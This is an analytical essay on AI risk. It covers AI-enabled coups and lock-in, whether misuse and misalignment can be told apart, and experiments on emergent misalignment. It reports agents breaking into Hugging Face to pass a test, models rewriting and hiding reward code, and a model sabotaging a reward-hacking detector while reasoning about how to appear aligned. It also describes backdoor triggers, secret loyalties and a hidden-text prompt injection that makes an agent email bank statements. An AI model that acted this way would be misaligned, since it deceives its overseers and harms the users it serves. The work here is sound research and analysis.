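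The person who seizes power might run a company instead of a country. In another of Forethought's illustrations, a firm's AI automates its research and then most other work, and the firm builds huge numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the firm, the chief executive has the robots make swarms of tiny drones and uses them against military and government leaders. Other routes include hacking military robots, planting secret loyalties in them, and using superhuman political advice to win elections and then dismantle the limits on executive power.

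These routes all need AI far more capable than today's, and most need AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas like weapons development, strategy and hacking. In April 2025 Forethought reported that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years. If they are right, the danger could begin between 2030 and 2035, which is later than AI fraud began but not in the distant future.

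### How long such a regime could last

"Lock-in" is researchers' term for a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse. The idea that AI could cause it has a mixed reputation even among people who take advanced AI seriously. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said it rested partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel.

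Riedel later made the argument properly with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). The goals of human institutions drift because the people who hold them die, change their minds or choose successors who disagree. An AI system's goals are stored as digital data, and a regime can preserve data almost perfectly by keeping many copies and correcting any that differ. It could regularly compare its working AI systems with the stored original and restore those that had drifted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution built this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim that this would be technologically feasible if people can align AI, but not that it is likely.

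A regime's duration can matter even if it is less than a million years. If a regime has the same chance *p* of ending each year, it lasts 1/*p* years on average, and its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of ending each year | Average duration | Time until it is as likely as not to have ended | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 34 years | 13% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 138 years | 61% |
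| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 693 years | 90% |

Harm from misuse can begin soon and still last for centuries. If a coup succeeds in 2032 and the regime has a 2% chance of ending each year, it will probably be gone by about 2066. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the regime has an even chance of surviving until 2725, almost 700 years after the coup.

The yearly risk is a sum of several dangers, and AI wouldn't reduce them all equally. Suppose the 2% consists of 0.9% from disloyal insiders, 0.5% from fights over the succession, 0.3% from popular revolt and 0.3% from foreign powers. If AI removed the first three completely, the regime would last 333 years on average. To raise that average to 1,000 years, AI would also have to cut the foreign danger by two thirds. Removing the last few tenths of a percentage point would extend the regime the most, but they are probably the hardest to remove.

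Even if AI is unlikely to make regimes more durable, the small chance that it would can account for most of a regime's expected duration. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a regime with AI would have the usual 2% yearly risk of ending, and a 10% chance that the risk would be 0.1%. The expected duration is then 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 145 years, and more than two thirds of it comes from the less likely case. This reasoning is easy to abuse, though. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million-year regime would add another 1,000 years to the expected duration, and nobody has a good way to check whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The calculation is a reason to take duration seriously, but it can't be used to estimate how probable lock-in is.

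### War and weapons

Some harms, such as extinction, last without a regime to maintain them. *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024) surveys ways human decisions about AI could lead to extinction or something as bad. Martin considers war the biggest threat overall, because people have often used new technology destructively in war and it is well understood how a great-power war could lead to mass death.

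Martin sorts eight weapons technologies by when AI might make them much more dangerous. Biological weapons and cyberattacks come first, because much of the work is done in software and small groups can obtain the results. Martin places autonomous drones, automated military command and faster weapons research more than five years away, because armed forces are slow to develop and buy new systems. Advanced nuclear arms, weapons built with nanotechnology and weapons in orbit come last, because they face large manufacturing and physical obstacles. If this order is even roughly right, different kinds of misuse will begin at different times. People already use AI for hacking, while the misuse of an orbital weapon might be decades away.

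The effects could also be very hard to undo. In one of Martin's scenarios, AI puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of millions of people. Nobody can take the knowledge back, and each attack makes it harder to rebuild. In another, Western countries introduce mass surveillance to protect themselves from terrorists and rogue AI. The surveillance is meant to be temporary, but it becomes a permanent misuse of AI as the alliance slides into totalitarianism.

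Martin's survey includes some harms that nobody intends. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024), which introduces the survey, says that it covers reckless deployment as well as intentional harm. One of the two war scenarios starts when a Russian monitoring system malfunctions and NATO, alarmed, strikes first. That is closer to a mistake combined with a structural risk than to intentional misuse. A government deliberately releasing an engineered disease is a much clearer case of intentional misuse.

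Martin is less worried about totalitarianism than Forethought is, and rates a worldwide totalitarian takeover as severe but not very plausible. Totalitarian states have been rare, and Martin found no good evidence that AI would give them the extreme advantage needed to conquer or convert everyone else. Forethought could reply that these states have been rare partly because rulers needed many willing helpers, and that AI would remove that need. If so, their past rarity is a weaker guide to the future. But Martin is right that a coup in one country falls far short of control of the world. Martin's ratings are based on intuition, by the survey's own account, so they don't settle the disagreement.

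### Why obedient AI makes misuse more dangerous

A dictator's robots have to do what the dictator wants, and alignment research usually aims to make AI do what people want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) ask in *Misalignment or misuse?* whether this research therefore makes catastrophic misuse more likely. They are concerned with AGI, which they define as AI that surpasses people at virtually every kind of thinking, a stronger definition than Shah and colleagues use.

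They think a misaligned AGI might well disempower humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. An aligned AGI would be just as capable, but would use its abilities for whoever it was aligned with. If that person wanted to subjugate everyone else, the AGI would help. Such a plan would also require alignment, because nobody can carry out a long series of steps with a system that keeps pursuing something else.

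The philosopher Simon Friederich had argued in 2023 that this danger follows from the very definition of alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because the danger depends on whom the system is aligned with. An AGI that serves a general's goals gives no weight to anyone else's. If it served the goals of every being with moral standing, there would be nobody left over whose interests it could ignore. (They don't explain how it would reconcile all those goals, which would be difficult.)

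Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power for itself, but not obedient enough to be much use in a coup. Or it might pose both dangers, obeying well enough to carry out one catastrophic order but remaining likely to turn on its owner later.

Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A statically aligned AI keeps its owner's original goals even if the owner's goals change, while a dynamically aligned AI changes its goals to match. Suppose a general has an AI trained to defend the border, and a year later he decides to attack the parliament. A statically aligned AI would keep defending the border, but a dynamically aligned one would attack the parliament. Static alignment is therefore safer if the general turns bad, but it can leave the AI misaligned when the owner's goals change for good reasons. If an elected government makes peace and wants the AI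 to stand down, a statically aligned AI may refuse.

So alignment doesn't have to increase the danger of misuse, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think several of the techniques researchers use probably do increase it.

| Technique | What it does | Likely effect on catastrophic misuse, according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model towards answers that people rate highly | Raises it, by making the model more useful to harmful users and giving designers a way to instil new goals |
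| Constitutional AI | Does the same with ratings from another AI model | Raises it for the same reasons |
| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal activity, for example to make it more honest or less so | Raises it, by giving precise control to anyone with access to the model's internals |
| Corrigibility | Keeps a system open to correction from outside | Raises it, because a new owner can redirect the system to any purpose |
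| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | Need not raise it, and makes the model harder to trick |
| AI control | Aims to keep even a misaligned system from doing serious harm | Need not raise it, but is difficult to do without other drawbacks |

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" acknowledges that its method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Developers also use training on human and AI feedback to make models refuse harmful requests, which works against misuse. But users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a small amount of further training can remove them.

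People who can train a model are a bigger worry than people who only use it, because they can change how it behaves. A government that seizes a well-behaved model, or forces its makers to cooperate, can retrain it with the same methods that made it behave well. So can anyone who steals the model's weights, or anyone at all if the developer publishes them.

A highly capable agent with a settled goal of resisting misuse might be very hard to misuse. But customers don't want an assistant that resists them, and safety researchers want one they can correct. The central tradeoff seems to be that if nobody can change an AGI's goals, a usurper can't turn it against the public, but nobody can fix those goals if they were wrong from the start.

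Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore favour robustness and control, along with what they call "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone fine-grained command of an AI system. They also suggest AI that follows limited rules of thumb instead of planning, and goals with a definite end, such as having fun tonight rather than maximising pleasure. They are most hopeful about social measures. A slower race between developers, independent risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm should each reduce the danger of takeover or misuse without increasing the other. Publishing model weights is less clearly beneficial, because it helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely but also gives more people the chance to do harm.

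Their argument shows the direction of the effect better than its size. They say that it is speculative and covers only a few techniques, and they don't conclude that anyone should give up on alignment. It also leaves out what would happen without alignment research. Companies want obedient products because customers pay for them, so they would presumably develop much of this control anyway. Alignment researchers would then add to misuse only by making AI obedient sooner or more thoroughly.

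The same techniques can also help prevent coups. Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, which would presumably involve feedback training. Someone then has to decide what the law means in doubtful cases. If the AI defers to the intentions of the people who wrote its rules, those people gain far too much power, and if it defers completely to a committee, the committee can use it to stage a coup.

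### Rivals, breakdowns and defectors

Even a ruler with a perfectly loyal army could be overthrown by other countries. Forethought therefore accepts that lock-in would require global dominance. It thinks a coup in the country that leads in AI might bring such dominance if fast progress put that country far ahead of all others. A coup could not lead to lock-in this way if several countries stayed roughly level.

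But a regime can last a long time despite strong rivals. The same family has ruled North Korea for three generations with human soldiers and officials, even though the country has had far more powerful enemies since 1948. Those enemies have judged that removing the regime would not be worth it. The existence of rivals is therefore a good reason to doubt that a regime would last a million years, but a much weaker one if the span is a hundred years.

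The machinery could also fail. AI secret police would have to be much more reliable than today's AI agents, which have deleted databases and faked their results. Even reliable systems might share a weakness. Forethought warns that if one AI project designs most of a country's military systems, a hacker could exploit the same flaw in all of them at once. It treats this as a way to carry out a coup, but rebels or a foreign power could also use the flaw against the new ruler. Buying from several independent suppliers would make the army less vulnerable, but it would also make it harder for one person to secure the loyalty of the whole force. Backup copies would help little, because they protect against random errors but would contain the same flaw.

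Before any of this, the plotters still need engineers to train the systems and officers to approve them, and any of these people could expose the plot. That is probably the best protection at present, but it gets weaker as AI companies automate their own research. In one of Forethought's illustrations, the head of a national AI project gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, so hardly anyone is left to notice by the time he has something to hide. Secrecy isn't always necessary either, since a head of state can publicly demand that the army's robots obey the commander-in-chief.

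### Whether misalignment would strike first

A lasting dictatorship run with AI requires AI that stays obedient. Someone who expects alignment to be very difficult can therefore argue that misaligned systems would take over before any dictator could rule for centuries. Martin's scenarios do assume that AI is aligned well enough, and advances slowly enough, for people to remain the main actors.

Forethought thinks AI-enabled coups are a danger whether or not the AI systems are aligned. Few people would risk using systems that are obviously misaligned, but if the systems only pretend to be loyal, the coup might succeed and the systems might later remove the new ruler. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* adds that the coup would make this removal easier, because the plotters have to trust the AI to seize power at a time when they can't easily use people to keep it in check.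 A short period of misuse would then be followed by a misaligned takeover that could last a very long time.

The objection is much weaker when applied to war and weapons. A person who wants to release an engineered disease needs an AI system's help for only a few weeks or months. The deaths would be permanent even if the system later acted against that person.

The view that misuse is only a near-term danger becomes less convincing as alignment improves. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI is misaligned and takes over, and that if it is obedient instead, there is a 10% chance that someone uses it to set up a lasting dictatorship. The overall chance of dictatorship is then 10% of the remaining 70%, or 7%. If better alignment reduces the chance of a takeover to 10%, the chance of dictatorship rises to 9%. On these invented figures, alignment research is well worth doing, because it reduces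 the combined risk from 37% to 19%. But lasting misuse then makes up nearly half of the combined risk, up from about a fifth.

This objection does little to support pairing misuse with near-term risk and misalignment with long-term risk. If misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe before misuse could produce a lasting dictatorship, then misalignment is the earlier and more urgent danger.

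## The view that misuse and misalignment cannot be cleanly separated

Some researchers think that misuse and misalignment aren't separate kinds of risk at all. If they're right, the split between the two can't be a split between near-term and long-term risk.

A few cases that are hard to classify as misuse or misalignment wouldn't refute the pairing of misuse with near-term risk and misalignment with long-term risk. Day and night are useful categories even though nobody can say exactly when dusk ends. Mixed cases would seriously weaken the pairing only if they were common or included the worst disasters.

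### Harm that no single actor explains

In the 2010s people usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents, where "accident" covered any harm from a system behaving in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories describe only the last step before the harm, either a person misusing the technology or a system failing, when earlier steps often matter more.

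Their historical example is the railways before the First World War, which ran as their designers intended and which nobody misused. Because European train timetables interlocked, armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, which historians still debate, this helped turn a set of mostly defensive decisions into a huge war.

AI might create similar pressure. A nuclear state deters its enemies by being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helps a rival track the state's hidden submarines and missiles, the state may feel that it has to escalate first in a crisis. A nuclear war could start this way without any AI system taking part in the fighting.

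Outside pressure can also make AI systems themselves more dangerous. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

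Zwetsloot and Dafoe test for a structural cause by imagining a change in one person's behaviour. If a would-be terrorist loses access to a drone, or a careless engineer takes more care, the risk falls. But if the cause is structural, the risk stays about the same, because someone else would probably do much the same thing. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

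They want this perspective to supplement the other two. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, stresses that structure is a way of looking at any risk. The Uber crash involved both poor judgement and bad incentives, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural. In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) proposes that researchers map and simulate these pressures and run games based on them to prepare policymakers and security officials.

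This view implies that pairing misuse with near-term risk and misalignment with long-term risk is incomplete, but it doesn't refute the pairing. Someone could accept everything Zwetsloot and Dafoe say about incentives and still believe misuse will come before misalignment.

### Whose values a disaster serves

Grace (2020) argues in *Misalignment and misuse* that a single disaster can require both misuse and misalignment. Grace starts by distinguishing disasters by who wanted the outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators didn't. In an accident, it happened through error, against the wishes of those in power.

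Grace then imagines Bob, who can buy an AI system to plan his company's strategy. His business will thrive if he buys it and struggle if he doesn't. Bob suspects that if people keep buying such systems, the systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys one anyway, much as company owners use petrol vehicles even if they expect climate change to be catastrophic. Over the centuries the systems gather resources and influence, and they eventually devote the whole universe to keeping a collection of 21st-century businesses nominally successful.

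The AI systems' own values win, which suggests misalignment. But the systems win only because people like Bob knowingly choose them, which sounds like misuse to Grace. The outcome may also be an accident by the legislators or manufacturers who left the decision to Bob. Grace concludes that it required both misuse by Bob and a misaligned AI, and that this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

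"Misuser" seems too strong a word for Bob. He wants a thriving business and tolerates the ruined future that may come with it, so he isn't misusing the system even on Grace's definition. If he refused to buy it, his competitors would still buy theirs and little would change, which makes the cause structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. A better description is misaligned AI that spreads because the harm falls on people other than its buyers.

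It still complicates the pairing, because Bob's decision and its consequences are so far apart in time. The harm comes very late, but preventing it means acting almost as far in advance, since the systems will be hard to remove once every company depends on them. Calling this a long-term risk would therefore be misleading about when anyone could prevent the harm, even though the harm itself is long-term.

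### Blame, intent and known side effects

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) objects to what the labels imply about blame. He argues that most existential risk ("x-risk") from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because other people will bear much of the danger. Calling a resulting catastrophe an "accident" would make it sound unforeseeable, when some of those responsible would almost certainly have known better. "Misuse" would wrongly suggest that someone intended it, since hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. But Krueger thinks many people would accept some risk of that in exchange for a large personal benefit.

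Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, replied that calling something an accident doesn't excuse anyone. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought that calling something "structural" does excuse people, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger thought this was a good point but worried that people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

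Rob Bensinger, another commenter, defended the underlying concepts, whatever people call them. He distinguishes cases by whether the developers intended the terrible thing their AGI did. If someone tries to become a dictator but fails to align the AI, Bensinger counts the result as an accident, because what a person wanted to do with an AI doesn't matter if they can't get it to do it.

That works if the AI never obeys the dictator. It works less well if the AI helps him capture the capital and turns on him a year later. People would then have died from misuse while the AI was doing what he wanted, and from misalignment after it stopped.

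Krueger asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that they could predict it, and told another commenter that "a known side-effect is not an accident". This is the most important point in the exchange, because a choice between "intended" and "not intended" leaves no good place for harm that people foresee and accept. A comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* suggests borrowing a finer scale from the law:

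| Grade | What the person knew or wanted |
|---|---|
| Intent | They wanted the harm |
| Oblique intent | They knew the harm would be a side effect |
| Recklessness | They knew there was a chance of it |
| Negligence | They should have known there was a chance of it |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected them to know |

Most of what Krueger fears falls in the three middle grades. So does Bob's purchase.

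The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described a case that is hard to place even on this scale. Two countries go to war, and the generals on each side tell their AGI to win, accepting that people will die. Together the AGIs kill everyone. Neither AGI does anything its designers ruled out, and neither side wanted human extinction. Byrnes agreed that "accident" and "misuse" are a poor pair of alternatives here, but he still saw a fairly solid difference between an AGI that does what its designers intended and one that does what they never wanted. Krueger replied that intentions are best thought of as incomplete specifications, because the designers had never decided what they wanted in such a situation.

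Byrnes thinks cases where the designers' intentions are unclear are exceptions that people can usually set aside. For example, if a power-seeking AGI kills everyone, its designers plainly didn't intend that. He also finds the distinction between misuse and misalignment useful for newcomers, who tend to assume that anyone warning of an AI catastrophe means a villain using AI. So he and Krueger disagree largely about how common the unclear cases will be, which depends on what people ask AI systems to do.

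### What it means to misuse an agent

The spread of AI agents is a reason to expect more unclear cases. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research at OpenAI, Ngo (2024) proposes abandoning the distinction between misuse and misalignment. A person misuses an AI tool step by step, but misuses an AI agent by sending it off to do something harmful on its own. Ngo argues that this differs from misalignment only at the very beginning, because from then on the agent behaves much as it would if it had decided on the harm itself.

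Ngo also argues that researchers who work on preventing one of these dangers end up doing much of the work needed for the other.

| Problem in misalignment research | Similar problem in misuse research | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what an AI does | Monitoring what its users do | Much of the same infrastructure |
| Detecting a model that behaves well until it switches to a different plan | Detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has put into a model | Some input makes the model's behaviour change radically |
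| Stopping AIs from passing each other hidden messages | Stopping jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards | An input leads an AI to do something bad |

Ngo thinks that for governments, it matters more who is involved than whether a person or an AI had the idea. States have probably built most of the worst biological weapons, and they will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes it. Publishing AI models might then help the defenders more. People often focus instead on terrorists misusing published models, which is an argument against publishing them. Misaligned AI also poses very different problems depending on whether it is on one obscure server, in a product with a million users or throughout a major army.

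Ngo would replace the categories of misuse and misalignment with "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to seize power illegitimately. These might include terrorist cells or law-breaking corporations. He argues that it is usually unnecessary to know whether the people or the AIs are in charge. The important difference between coalitions is size, because small ones are dangerous when AI is widely available and large ones when a few organisations control it. He also hopes a common framework would stop AI safety from splitting along party lines, since he suspects Democrats worry more about small coalitions and Republicans about large ones.

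The Hugging Face break-in supports part of this argument. The company had to start cleaning up before it knew who was responsible, just as it would have after an attack by criminals. But the attack's origin became important once OpenAI had traced it to its own agents. OpenAI could then look for the cause in its training and its test, whereas police investigating a criminal attack would have looked for the people behind it.

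Ngo's idea of a misaligned coalition also excludes many harms. A chatbot that flatters its users isn't trying to seize power, and neither is a fraudster who imitates someone's grandson. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to get a passing score. The category fits coups and takeovers, so it might replace the labels "misuse" and "misalignment" for catastrophic harms, but not for most present harm.

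Even there, it sometimes matters whether an AI or a human is in charge. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a trade-off in which obedient AI makes an AI takeover less likely but a human takeover more likely. Anyone who counted both takeovers as the work of a misaligned coalition would find this trade-off hard to see.

### Three mixed cases

Three invented cases show where the definitions overlap and where neither fits.

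A woman asks her AI agent to find a cheap boiler. One web page it reads contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI agent to email its user's bank statements to a certain address. The agent has access to her mailbox and sends them.

This is misuse, because the thief who planted the text intended the harm and used an AI system to cause it. It fits Shah and colleagues' definition less well, because that definition makes the wrongdoer a user of the system, and the user here is a woman who wants a boiler. It is also misalignment in the wide sense, at least while the agent is sending the email, because neither the woman nor the agent's maker wanted the agent to serve a thief.

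Whether the agent has a lasting fault in its objective depends on what it would do if it knew that a stranger had written the text. If it would then ignore the instruction, it made an error. If it would obey anyway, because its training rewarded it for following any instruction it came across, an error doesn't explain what it did. To be misaligned in the strict sense, it would also have to know that its maker would object. "Misuse" is the best single label for the theft, but it doesn't explain why the theft worked.

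In a hypothetical case, three engineers at an AI company train a model to be secretly loyal to a political party. The company, unaware of this, sells the model to an election authority. The model works normally for two years, until a close election, when it hides complaints about fraud that helped the party.

The engineers intended this, but the company's directors and the election authority didn't. It is clearly misuse. Whether it is also misalignment depends on whose intentions count as the developer's. If the engineers' intentions count, the model is perfectly aligned. If the directors' count, it is misaligned in the wide sense, and also in the strict sense if the model represents that the directors would object. Both labels fit, because the engineers' misuse was to make a model that was misaligned with everyone else. Forethought's scenarios for AI-enabled coups include secret loyalties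 of this kind.

The case can also change over time. Suppose the party dissolves and the engineers come to regret what they did, but the model keeps burying complaints on behalf of the party's old allies. Nobody wants the harm any longer, though people started it deliberately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* allows for this kind of sequence, in which misuse enables misalignment. The misuse comes before the misalignment, as we would expect if misuse were the near-term risk and misalignment the long-term one, but they are stages of one event, and nobody could prevent the misalignment without dealing with the misuse.

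**A harmful engagement objective.** A company runs a companion chatbot for two million teenagers. It tests a version that was rewarded in training for longer conversations. Conversations get longer, but one teenager in 200 loses a serious amount of sleep. The executives read the results and release the new version to everyone, which harms about 10,000 teenagers.

The executives wanted the longer conversations. They foresaw the lost sleep but didn't want it, so this isn't misuse in the plain sense. Like the recommendation system that kept a video company's users awake, the chatbot does what its developer wants and is misaligned only in the wide sense.

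The legal scale describes the executives better than either label. They knew of only a small chance of harming any one teenager, which is recklessness, but they could be practically certain of harming thousands of the two million, which is closer to oblique intent. Competition may have pushed them towards the release, but the cause isn't purely structural, because they could have refused, which would have spared at least some of the 10,000 teenagers from losing sleep.

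| Case | Who intended the harm? | Misuse? | Misalignment, wide sense? | Misalignment, strict narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | The thief | Yes | Yes | Only if the agent knew its maker would object |
| Secret loyalty | The three engineers | Yes | Yes, by the directors' standard | Yes, if the model represents the directors' objection |
| Harmful engagement objective | Nobody, though the executives foresaw it | No | Yes | No |

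The definitions classify all three cases fairly clearly once it is clear whose intentions count, but one event can involve both misuse and misalignment. Misuse depends on what a person intended, while misalignment depends on how the AI's objective compares with what certain people wanted. The two are still distinct, just as a driver's drunkenness and a car's faulty brakes are different problems even when they occur together.

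### How existing lists of risks divide the causes

Published lists of AI risks give some idea of how often the causes are unclear. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024; updated version published in *Patterns*, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. Slattery and colleagues had enough information to sort 1,480 of them by cause.

| | Share of the sorted risks |
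|---|---|
| **What causes the risk** | |
| An AI system's decision or action | 42% |
| A human decision or action | 38% |
| Both together, or unclear | 20% |
| **Whether it is intentional** | |
| Intentional | 35% |
| Unintentional | 35% |
| Unclear, or could be either | 30% |

The usual contrast is between people who do harm on purpose and AI systems that do it unintentionally. The published combinations add up to about 23% of the sorted risks for people acting intentionally and about 20% for AI systems acting unintentionally, so more than half of the risks fit neither description. Only about another 8% involve AI systems acting intentionally, the category where an AI that knowingly defies its developer would naturally belong.

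These categories don't match misuse and misalignment exactly. Slattery and colleagues count a risk as intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal. The executives' decision about the chatbot would qualify, although it isn't misuse. Unintentional harm by AI includes ordinary mistakes as well as misalignment. The repository also sorts risks by type, and lists attacks that manipulate a model through its instructions under security, separately from misuse. The hijacked agent would probably count as a security risk, even though a thief is behind it.

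The percentages describe what people have written about AI risk, not how much harm occurs. A risk that appears in ten frameworks can count ten times, and severity doesn't affect the count, so a pandemic and plagiarism have equal weight. A single reviewer sorted each risk according to how its source presented it, and nobody outside the team has tested whether others would sort the risks the same way. The 42% and 38% therefore can't show whether AI systems or people are the greater danger, but they do show that the people who draw up these lists haven't agreed on a tidy division. Slattery and colleagues say that assigning each risk to a human or an AI is a simplification, since many risks arise from the interaction between them.

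The repository also has a "timing" category, which records whether a risk occurs before or after deployment, not whether it is near-term or long-term. Deployment here means the point at which the public, and not just the developer, is using the system. The repository places 13% of the risks before deployment and 62% after, and the rest are unclear or span both. An AI takeover in 2060 by a system already on sale would come after deployment. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 would presumably count as before deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

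### Whether different defences justify the labels

Shah and colleagues already accept that their categories overlap. They keep misuse and misalignment apart because defending against a hostile user is different from defending against a hostile model. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to drop the labels. (Allan Dafoe, who criticised the division into misuse and accidents in 2019, is one of the paper's authors, and structural risk now has its own place in the scheme.)

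To stop hostile users, a developer can offer its most dangerous models only to vetted customers, train the models to refuse harmful requests, and protect the weights from theft. It can test these defences by having its own staff try to misuse the models, giving them extra advantages because real attackers might put in more effort.

Very little of this helps if the model is the adversary. Confirming that a biologist is trustworthy doesn't stop a misaligned model from sabotaging her work. The developer instead needs to judge the model's outputs reliably, probably with help from other AI systems, and use those judgements to train it better. In case that fails, Shah and colleagues would treat the model like an untrusted employee, monitoring what it does and limiting what it can access.

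On Shah and colleagues' account, misalignment is a property of the model, so a developer could in principle find it by examining the model alone. Detecting misuse requires knowing circumstances outside the model, such as whether a persuasive email is for marketing or phishing.

Monitoring and access control appear in both sets of defences, as Ngo's comparison would suggest, but the right response to an alarm depends on its cause. A developer can restrict a hostile user's access, but this doesn't help if the model itself is hostile. Using the monitor's verdicts in training may then teach the model to hide its behaviour instead of changing it.

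The labels are therefore useful to a company that is protecting an aligned model from malicious outsiders, or well-meaning customers from a misaligned model. In mixed cases, Shah and colleagues expect that a developer can mostly combine the defences against misuse with those against misalignment. That seems right for the model with a secret loyalty, where the company needs both tighter control over who can change the model's training and tests for hidden triggers.

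The hijacked agent is a harder case for them. If the company classifies it as misuse and starts vetting customers, it will find nothing wrong with the woman who wants a boiler. Treating the agent as an untrusted employee, a defence against misalignment, would work much better. The agent could then read any page but would have to ask her before emailing her bank statements to a stranger.

The reply fails when the developer is at fault, because the scheme takes the developer's intent as its standard. The executives with the companion chatbot have no hostile user to keep out and no disobedient model to retrain. A regulator, or the prospect of paying damages to 10,000 families, might stop them. Similarly, when a government builds AI to use against its own citizens, its misuse has the same label as a terrorist's, but refusals and customer vetting can't stop it because it controls the training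 and decides who gets access.

Even where the defences against misuse and misalignment differ, the difference is not evidence of when each danger will arrive. A mixed case may have only one date. For example, the woman's bank statements leave her mailbox at the same moment whether we call the theft misuse or misalignment.

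## How far today's failures are from catastrophic misalignment

Someone who sees misalignment as a long-term risk can accept that chatbots flatter people and agents cheat, but worry instead about an AI system that permanently takes control away from people. They might argue that today's failures differ in kind from that catastrophe, or that such a system is still decades away. These claims are independent, because a catastrophe unlike anything seen so far could happen in two years, and one that grows directly out of today's failures could take fifty.

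### What today's failures lack

For several days, the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed some of the abilities that a takeover would require, but they had no objective that outlasted the task. They were only trying to get a passing score on a test, so they had no reason to prepare for anything after it ended.

Cheating could lead to something worse in two ways. Training that rewards cheating might change a model more broadly, making it deceptive or hostile in situations that have nothing to do with tests. Or the model might cheat just as it does now but gain the power to do much more damage. Suppose a company puts an agent in charge of a research programme for two years and scores it by the figures on a dashboard. The agent could guarantee a perfect score by taking over the dashboard and locking out anyone who might correct it. Its objective would be no stranger than those of models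 that cheat today, but the length of the job would give it a reason to plan ahead.

Nobody can safely run a full test of the second possibility. Researchers have tested the first one several times.

### Experiments on whether bad behaviour spreads

An early study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues at Anthropic, trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with political flattery and ending with falsifying a checklist to hide unfinished work. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had not seen in training. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model without this training never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter reduced the tampering but didn't eliminate it.

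Betley and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025; later version in *Nature*, 2026). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, some of its answers praised dictators, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humanity. They use "emergent misalignment" to mean broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

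| Further training given to GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to eight selected questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Code without security flaws | 0% |
| Code with security flaws that the answer doesn't mention | About 20% |
| Code with the same flaws, which the user requests for a security class | Almost none |

The last row suggests that flawed code alone isn't the cause. The model seems to have learned what sort of assistant would secretly give a customer bad code, and to have applied that elsewhere. The 20% rate is for questions that Betley and colleagues selected. On a larger set that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. In the *Nature* version, the rate reached 50% in some cases. They also trained a model to write flawed code only when the request contained a certain phrase. That model gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the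 phrase would have found nothing wrong.

Betley and colleagues gave their models bad examples on purpose. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) comes closer to what might happen by accident. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program quit early with a signal that counts as passing the tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing ones they knew it could cheat on.

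At about the same time as the model learned to cheat, its behaviour got sharply worse on all the researchers' tests of misalignment, although nobody had trained it to do anything else wrong. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. It did hardly any of this before it learned to cheat.

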